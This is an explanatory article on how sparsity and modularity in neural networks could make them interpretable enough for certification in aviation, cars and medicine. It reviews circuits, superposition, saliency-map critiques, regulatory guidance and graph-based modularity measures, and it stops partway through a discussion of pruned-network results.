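# Sparsity and modularity inside neural networks as a route to transparency in safety-critical uses

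## What sparsity and modularity mean in a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose how to arrange the steps and how to train the network, but training sets the numbers that the steps use. A large model has billions of these numbers, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs on example data are right. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

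A neural network may pass every test its makers thought of, and they may still be unable to explain how it reaches its answers. This is a problem in aviation, medicine, cars and other fields where someone has to account for what a system did and why. Sparsity and modularity are structural properties that might make a network easier to explain. Roughly, a network is sparse when most of its connections are missing or most of its units are inactive at any moment, and modular when it divides into parts that interact little with one another.

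### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron is one unit of the network. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each weight w is the learned strength of one connection. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

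Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −4 and a bias of −1. With inputs 2 and 1, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −3 and ReLU sets the activation to zero. Sparse weights and sparse activations are therefore different properties, because activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed after training.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In an ordinary network, or dense model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each neuron takes input from nearly every neuron in the previous layer.

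### Inside a transformer

Language models and many recent vision models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

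Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token at a time, and their hidden units are the transformer's neurons. LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, recentres and rescales the stream before a block takes its input from it. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the activation of a single neuron as

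aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · LN(x))

where x is the token's residual stream, LN is LayerNorm, and the dot means the same weighted sum as before. The block then multiplies aᵢ by a fixed list of learned numbers, the neuron's output vector, and adds the product to the stream.

All this makes a transformer harder to trace than a plain stack of layers. Everything passes through the same narrow stream. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its entries by a hundred to one. LayerNorm also links components indirectly. It divides the stream by a measure of its overall spread, so a component can slightly shift a neuron's activation by changing the divisor, even if the neuron has no weight on anything the component wrote.

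### Few connections, few active units, separate parts

Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight contributes nothing on any input, so a reader can always ignore that connection. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models, the sparsest of which had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

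Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active, or matter, on any one input. All the connections stay in place, and which neurons are active changes with the input. Gao and colleagues also imposed mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero, but neither activation sparsity nor weight sparsity implies the other. For example, a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most of its neurons are inactive on each token, but almost none of its weights are zero.

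Fewer connections make it easier to trace why a particular neuron was active. If the neuron comes after three dense layers of 1,000 units each, there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 paths back through those layers, or a billion. If every neuron has only two incoming connections, there are 2 × 2 × 2 paths, or eight. These run over at most 14 connections, few enough for a person to draw on an index card.

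Activation sparsity also reduces the billion paths, but only for one input at a time. If one unit in four is active in each layer, about 16 million paths (250 × 250 × 250) are active for a given input, and a different 16 million may be active for the next. This makes an explanation of one decision shorter, but that explanation may not apply to the next decision.

The figure of a billion paths somewhat overstates how hard a dense network is to understand, since many of the paths contribute almost nothing and a reader could reasonably skip them. But the reader would then have to show that the skipped contributions are negligible in total. A path through a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing, so the reader can skip it without showing this.

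Modularity concerns how the connections are arranged rather than how many there are. A module is a group of neurons more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works on the insides of deep networks, calls modularity a common principle of engineered systems because it lets people understand a system by analysing its parts separately. If each 1,000-unit layer in the example were split into ten groups of 100, with no connections between groups, tracing a neuron would involve a million paths, all inside one group, and the reader could ignore the other nine-tenths of the network. Each neuron would still have 100 inputs, so a modular network can be dense within its modules. A network whose few connections run at random among all its neurons is sparse but has no meaningful modules.

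Modules in real networks are rarely completely separate. Räuker and colleagues distinguish "hard" modularity, where a designer builds separate branches into the network, from a "softer" form in which the modules stay connected but compete for access to information. The distinction between structural and functional modularity matters more to someone checking a system. Structural modularity is how cleanly the graph of weights splits into groups, while functional modularity is how far different tasks or functions use separate parts of the network. Suppose a driving network has two tightly connected groups of neurons. If one group handles pedestrians and the other handles traffic lights, an assessor can study the pedestrian group by itself. If both groups handle both jobs, the structural split does not help the assessor.

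### Neurons with more than one meaning

Eight paths are easy to read only if each neuron along them represents something, preferably one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, so it was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

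A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is polysemantic. The number of possible readings multiplies along a path. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single connection amounts to 25 that a reader cannot consider individually. A path of three connections runs through four neurons, so if each neuron has five meanings, the path has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible readings. The eight paths of the sparse example would then have 5,000 possible readings in total.

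A leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Each concept (researchers usually say "feature") is then a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron is part of several patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

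Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show how overlapping can work when few concepts are present at once, using an example that stores three colours in two neurons. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Drawn as arrows, these are equally spaced around a circle. A mixture is stored by multiplying each colour's pair by the amount of that colour and adding the results. A dark red, with one-third red and no green or blue, gives (1/3, 0). A salmon, with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue, also gives (1/3, 0), because the green and blue cancel part of the red. Nobody could tell from the activations alone which of the two colours was stored. But if at most two of the three colours ever occur together, salmon never arises, and every mixture that does arise has its own pair of activations.

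Networks can learn arrangements like this without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

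In these experiments, "sparse" means that a concept rarely appears in the data, not that the network has few connections. The link to connections comes from a conjecture in the same work that the networks people use in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, a dense network is a compressed version of a larger one in which each concept has its own neuron and few connections. Much of the theoretical case for weight sparsity is that training the larger, sparse network directly would leave less to untangle. Gao and colleagues add a simpler reason. When each neuron can take input from only a few entries of the residual stream and add output to only a few, training has little scope to spread one concept across many entries.

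A sparse autoencoder attacks the same problem from outside. Researchers leave the original network as it is and train a second one to rewrite its activations as a few active features from a large learned list. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate, while the penalty on the total size of the entries in z pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The resulting features are often much easier to name than neurons. However, they belong to the second network, and any part of the original activations that it fails to reconstruct remains unexplained.

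### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a small set of units and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car-detecting neuron back to earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Windows excite the car neuron when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the car signal spreads across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

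A plausible circuit diagram still needs testing, and the basic test is ablation, which means switching a unit off to see what depends on it. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron detects only dogs, switching it off should make the network worse at classifying dogs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. The two methods can give different results. For example, suppose a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every input. It carries almost no information, but the later layers were trained with that steady 5, so setting it to zero may disrupt them badly. Setting it to its mean changes almost nothing, which better reflects how little information the neuron carries. Räuker and colleagues also warn that the effect of disabling a neuron can depend on which others are disabled with it.

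Pruning means removing weights or units from a network, either to shrink it or to isolate the part behind one behaviour. Researchers often find circuits this way. They call a circuit faithful to the degree that it does what the full network does, by the same mechanism. It is hard to show that the mechanism is the same, because a circuit can match the network's answers on a set of examples but compute them differently.

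### After-the-fact explanation and readable structure

Many tools for explaining a network's decisions do not involve circuits. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over the input image that colours each pixel according to how strongly the output would react to a small change in it. A hospital might use one to see that the classification of a scan depended on the edge of a shadow. The map would not show what the network did with that edge, which is the main limitation that Barez and colleagues raise. They also report that some of these methods were insensitive to the network's parameters, which casts doubt on them as explanations of the network.

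A separate procedure produces a heat map after the network has made its decision. A diagram of structure that can be read in the network itself shows the weights and activations that produce the output. If complete, such a diagram could not misrepresent the network's computation, though it could easily be too large to follow. Sparse autoencoders fall in between because they describe what happens inside the network, but through a second trained model. This distinction is separate from the one Räuker and colleagues draw between intrinsic methods, which train a network to be easier to study, and post hoc methods, which work on a finished network. Someone with a finished network can still look for readable structure in it, if training happened to leave any.

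### Does simpler wiring mean simpler computation?

OpenAI hopes that a network with few connections per neuron will be simpler and easier to understand, and calls this the "central research bet" of its sparse-model work. But the neurons in a sparse network may be just as polysemantic as those in a dense one, and Räuker and colleagues cite a study of pruned networks that found no gain in the interpretability of individual neurons. The computation in a densely connected network may also be fairly simple. Knittel and Pfister examined GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 language models, which have ordinary dense weights, and could closely reproduce a neuron's activations from a small subset of the earlier units that feed it.

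Direct comparisons of sparse and dense models also disagree. Gao and colleagues found that circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller in their weight-sparse models than in dense models of comparable overall performance. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers and found that the weights became more modular, but nothing else became simpler than in the dense model. The pruned circuits had far fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights everywhere, and they had no fewer units.

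The settings differ a good deal, since Gao and colleagues trained language models to be sparse from the start and Zhang pruned vision models. But the factor of 16 also compares numbers of connections, and in Zhang's circuits the number of connections fell while the number of units did not. A low connection count is therefore weak evidence by itself. It becomes much stronger if the circuit also has fewer units and a person can say what each of them does.

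## What safety-critical industries need to know about a network

The industries that build airliners, cars and medical devices have established ways of showing that their software is safe. These methods depend on people being able to read a program and say what each part does. People cannot do this with a deep network, so regulators have had to decide what to accept instead. Their decisions largely determine how useful a readable circuit is to the people who approve these systems.

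### How engineers assure conventional software

Aviation has the most explicit method for deciding how much evidence software needs. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure could be, from level A, where it could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must produce more evidence for the levels with more severe failures.

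The evidence starts with requirements. An airliner's thrust reverser, for example, redirects engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. One requirement might be that it deploys only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the pilot has pulled the lever. Engineers break this down into more detailed requirements, and programmers write code and testers write tests for each one. They all keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests.

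Traceability works in both directions. An assessor can start from a requirement and find the lines of code that implement it, or start from a line of code and check which requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for.

Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which engineers call structural coverage. For level A software the criterion is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is an expression in the code that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the separate true-or-false inputs to it. The tests must reach every entry and exit point of the program, give every condition and every decision both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The reverser has a decision with two conditions:

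deploy = (weight on wheels) AND (lever pulled)

Three tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Lever pulled | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the lever. The outcome changes in both cases. If the programmer typed OR instead of AND by mistake, a tester who tried only "both true" and "both false" would get the right answers and miss the error. Test 2 reveals it, because with OR the reverser would deploy in flight.

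Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

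People who did not write the code then review the requirements, the code and the tests. In some industries the developer also assembles this material into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, requires one. A safety case typically divides a broad claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test result or an analysis to support it.

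### Where a learned network breaks the chain

Suppose the aircraft also has a network that finds the runway in camera images. Engineers can still write a top-level requirement, such as finding the runway on 99.9% of daylight approaches. They cannot write the detailed requirements beneath it, because nobody knows how to write rules for which patterns of pixels are runways. The training images have to stand in for the missing requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, list this as the first difficulty in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that the intended behaviour emerges from training and is not written down as a list of requirements.

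SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their draft aviation standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design of a learned model as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to trace the data and the training process instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the records should run from the raw data to the final model, so that engineers and auditors can find the causes of anomalies. An assessor can use these records to learn which images and which training run produced the weights, but not which weights detect the runway's edges or whether some have a function nobody asked for.

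Structural coverage fails more completely. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and every neuron is computed for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Treating each ReLU neuron as a condition that is either on or off doesn't solve the problem, because 1,000 such neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and the tester would have no requirement that specifies which patterns are right.

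A weaker measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests that increased neuron coverage and found that the resulting test suites detected fewer defects. Testers learn little from activating a neuron if nobody knows what it does.

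Independent reviewers can check that the code running a network multiplies correctly, but the network's design is in its weights, and they can't evaluate that design by reading a list of a million weights.

These gaps leave the safety case without enough evidence. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), working at the car supplier Continental, drafted a template for the missing part of the safety case in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. They divide failures specific to neural networks into sensitivity to small input changes, wrong internal representation or logic, and poor performance on inputs that unrepresentative training data didn't cover. Testing and robustness analysis address much of this, but they argue that the inputs to a driving system are too varied for tests alone, so the safety case also needs evidence that the network's internal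 structure is sensible. For example, a network that classifies speed-limit signs should be able to detect and distinguish digits.

To get such evidence, they propose pruning weak connections, finding intermediate outputs that mean something to a person, and splitting the network there into smaller parts. Their experiment tested only the search for meaningful outputs. They trained a small classifier that recognized 15 classes of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, then looked inside it for a pattern of activations that marked where the digit 3 appeared. Their best method scored an average of 0.47 for overlap with the digit's true position, where 1 is a perfect match. They could set more than half the entries in the patterns to zero without making detection worse. These results modestly support the idea that a network contains sparse, nameable concepts, but don't yet show that it can be split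 at them.

### Who needs an explanation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA defines explainability as giving people information they can understand and rely on about how an application produces its results. The detail and timing should suit the audience, which EASA divides into developers, certifiers, operators and those who analyse events afterwards, such as accident investigators.

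A developer wants to find and fix errors. If the runway network fails when the sun is low, the developer needs to know whether glare hides the runway's edges or the network was relying on shadows that are missing at that hour. The two faults require different training data, and a detailed account of the mechanism could distinguish them.

An assessor needs much of the same detail to decide whether the developer's evidence supports the developer's claims. Assessors did not build the network and have limited time, so they need material they can check for themselves, preferably without repeating the whole development.

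A circuit diagram of a network is no use to an operator such as a pilot on approach, who has seconds to decide whether to rely on the runway display. EASA asks for an indication of the system's confidence in its output, and for monitoring of whether the inputs are within the operational design domain, the range of conditions the component was designed for. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track their processing.

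Accident investigators have months, but they need to explain one particular event. EASA asks for recordings that let investigators accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and for crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. It does not ask for recordings of every neuron's activation, which may be unnecessary. EASA's guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval, so an investigator with the exact inputs and the same model could in principle run it again and recompute every activation. That would explain the accident only if someone could interpret the activations.

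EASA's four groups do not include the people a system's decisions affect, such as a patient whose scan a network marks as low priority. These people may need the main reasons for a decision and some way to contest it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some of them the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers certain decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect a person. A diagram of the network's connections would not provide that explanation, although someone writing the explanation might want one.

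Readable structure would therefore mainly serve developers, assessors and investigators. EASA notes that people who develop a system or analyse it after operation want a very detailed view of its inner workings.

### What the rules require

EASA comes closest to requiring insight into a network's internals. In Issue 02, it asks applicants to identify everyone other than end users who needs an explanation, describe what each needs, and document methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. The absence of unintended behaviours is very hard to establish from outside the network, because a test reveals such a behaviour only by triggering it.

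But Issue 02 lets applicants choose the method. They may explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both. Some of EASA's examples for image networks concern internals, such as pictures of what filters detect and inputs that strongly activate them, but EASA also includes saliency maps. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them.

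EASA concedes that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Whatever explanation method an applicant uses, EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, where failures could be catastrophic or hazardous, because it has too little operating experience and lacks accepted ways to meet some objectives.

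These documents are still guidance but are on the way to becoming rules. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate with no human present.

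For an Asia-Pacific conference in September, EASA (2026) drew up questions that aviation authorities might put to applicants. They cover the system's purpose, its data, its test evidence, the human role and monitoring in service. None concerns what the neurons or weights do, and in the accompanying text EASA asks only for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A conventional algorithm could do the same job but would need more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins documented the network's design, intended use, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence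 could show compliance. The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence on: precision, intended and unintended behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Applicants can measure these from data, inputs and outputs, without identifying a circuit in the network.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE takes a similar approach. Its August 2025 draft covers only models trained in advance on labelled examples, up to level C. It treats safety in machine learning as performance against agreed thresholds. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

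For cars, ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at its strictest integrity level, but the standard was written for conventional software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI. It calls for an assurance argument specific to the AI system, supported by safety requirements, suitable data, verification and validation, and measures during operation. Explainability can support that argument, but the document does not prescribe a readable architecture. A manufacturer could rely mainly on tests and monitoring if an assessor found them convincing.

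Medical regulators are more explicit that an explanation may not exist. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The principles are not binding, and a manufacturer can follow them by giving clinicians and patients clear information about performance and limitations.

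Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It mostly requires documentation, covering accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and instructions for use. Providers must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, resist relying on it automatically, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular one.

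These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment that postponed them began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Act affects aircraft and cars indirectly, since legislators must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries. This is why EASA drafted its 2025 proposal.

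### The case against after-the-fact explanations

Since the rules leave the method open, a manufacturer could train an ordinary dense network and add saliency maps afterwards. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any map that explained its decisions should have changed a great deal, but some did not.

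When researchers randomised the higher layers of a network, the saliency maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a late layer's activations by their influence on the output. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They still traced the outline of the object, much as a simple edge detector would with no training. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again gave maps similar to those from properly trained networks. A person might find such a map convincing because it outlines the right object, even though it reveals little about what the network learned.

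Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, objects to relying on separate explanations, even if an assessor allows only the methods that passed. If an explanation always matched the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones. Rudin therefore wants people to use models they can read directly.

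For many problems where the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of previous convictions, Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate. A few rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. The evidence is weaker for raw images and text, where nobody can write a short rule over individual pixels. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, but a person still has to judge why the network rates two patches as similar. Sparse and modular networks are another attempt to build models that people can read directly for this kind of data.

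In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations. They raise the same limitation of heat maps as Barez and colleagues, and add that clinicians tend to assume the model relied on whatever they would have looked for themselves. Unlike Rudin, they recommend thorough validation, including on patients from elsewhere, in place of explanations for individual decisions.

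Medicine has precedents for this. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century with good evidence that it worked but without knowing how.

More recent studies of medical heat maps mostly support the sceptics. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians predictions from models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points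 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are evidence against heat maps as a safeguard for clinicians. They are weaker evidence about explanations for a trained assessor with more time, or about other kinds of explanation.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, give evidence both for and against relying on validation in place of an explanation. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same systems (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but only 0.815 on images from a third. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia when the rates differ so much. Testing at another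 hospital revealed a weakness that ordinary testing had missed, without anyone examining the network's circuits. But the researchers had to think of testing elsewhere and have a suitable hospital available.

Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, its chance of running n hours without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p hours. For aviation failures classed as "major", the usual limit is one in 100,000 flight hours, so testers need 300,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could complete them in a year. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit is one in a billion hours, so testers need three billion hours, which would take 10,000 aircraft a century at the same rate.

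Butler and Finelli made the same point about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). It is a large part of why aviation relies on traceability, coverage and review for its most critical programs. Validated performance therefore seems sufficient for an altitude adviser that a pilot can ignore, and for many diagnostic tools. The case for relying on it alone is much weaker for functions at levels A and B, because an assessor of conventional software would rely on the design there, and a learned network has no readable design.

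### What an assessor would want from readable structure

For a circuit to fill that gap, an assessor would want evidence on four points:

- Completeness: the circuit accounts for all of the behaviour at issue, and the developer can put a limit on what the rest of the network contributes. Otherwise the unexplained remainder could contain the equivalent of code with no requirement.
- Faithfulness: the full network really uses the circuit. At a minimum, the circuit should change when someone randomises the network's weights.
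- Stability across retraining: a new version of the network, trained on updated data, keeps recognisably the same circuit. EASA expects manufacturers to update models offline through controlled changes, and if each update rearranges the circuit, reviewers have to start again.
- Cover for rare inputs: the explanation holds in conditions that seldom occur, such as a runway half covered in snow. A developer who finds the circuit using common examples may leave out neurons that matter only in those conditions.

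## Measuring how modular a network is

Any network can be divided into groups of neurons, so an assessor who wants to review modules one at a time needs evidence that a particular division reflects something real. Researchers measure structural modularity from the weights alone and functional modularity by testing what each part does, and the two measurements often give different results.

### From a network to a graph

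A graph is a set of points with links between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) turn an image classifier into a graph by making every neuron a point, including the input pixels and output units. They link neurons in adjacent layers, using the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the link. A weight of −3 therefore counts the same as a weight of 3, since either lets one neuron strongly affect the other. The graph omits biases and neurons that have lost all their connections.

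Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, need a slightly different graph. Each point is a channel, the full map of outputs from one filter. The strength of a link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting them.

Building the graph requires no data, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of test images. For the same reason, it gives no information about what any group of neurons does.

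### The normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into k groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave group X. vol(X) is the sum of the strengths of every neuron's links in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A lower score means the groups are more clearly separated.

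Four neurons form a chain, A–B–C–D. The links A–B and C–D have strength 4, and the link B–C has strength 1. Adding up the link strengths at each neuron gives totals of 4, 5, 5 and 4. The natural split puts A with B and C with D. Each group then has a total of 9, of which 1 comes from the link to the other group, so the score is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If A is grouped with D and B with C instead, both strong links cross between the groups, and the score rises to 8/8 + 8/10 = 1.8.

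Dividing by each group's total keeps a split from scoring well just because it separates one neuron with few links from the rest. With A by itself, the score is 4/4 + 4/14, or about 1.29, because all of A's links leave its group.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups. For the natural split, this is 0.22/2, or 11%.

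### Finding the groups

Trying every possible split becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron a few coordinates, so that strongly linked neurons have similar ones, and then groups neurons with similar coordinates.

The coordinates come from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. If each neuron is assigned a number, the Laplacian subtracts the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by link strength, from each neuron's number. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that this operation only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, every neuron's number is close to its neighbours' average, so the numbers change little within a tightly linked group.

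One eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0, gives every neuron the same number, so it can't separate them. The next one for the four-neuron chain is (1, 0.8, −0.8, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2. For example, the weighted average of B's neighbours is (4 × 1 + 1 × −0.8)/5 = 0.64, which differs from B's own value of 0.8 by 0.16, or 0.2 times 0.8. The signs separate A and B from C and D, which is the natural split. To find k groups in a large network, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each neuron's k values as coordinates, and groups nearby points with a standard clustering method.

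### Why the score needs shuffled copies

A network can have a low n-cut without any interesting structure, because a network with few links is easier to divide. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels, and the networks never did better than guessing. With 12 groups, their n-cut was about 10.29 before pruning and 9.34 after pruning removed 90% of the weights.

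To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated the process 50 times. Shuffled copies of the random-label networks averaged 9.33, so the arrangement of their weights contributed nothing. A network whose arrangement is no better than random has about a 2% chance of scoring better than all 50 shuffled copies.

The four-neuron chain fails this kind of test because it has too few neurons for even a very clean split to be unlikely by chance. Its strengths of 4, 1 and 4 have three possible orders along the chain. Two give a best score of 1.0 and the third, the original order, gives 0.22, so a random rearrangement matches the original score one time in three.

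### Which networks beat their shuffles

The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. The networks were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers. Each had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers pruned 90% of the weights. Seven of the ten networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were more modular than all their shuffles, as were all ten trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, only one was more modular than all its shuffles, and five were less modular than all of theirs.

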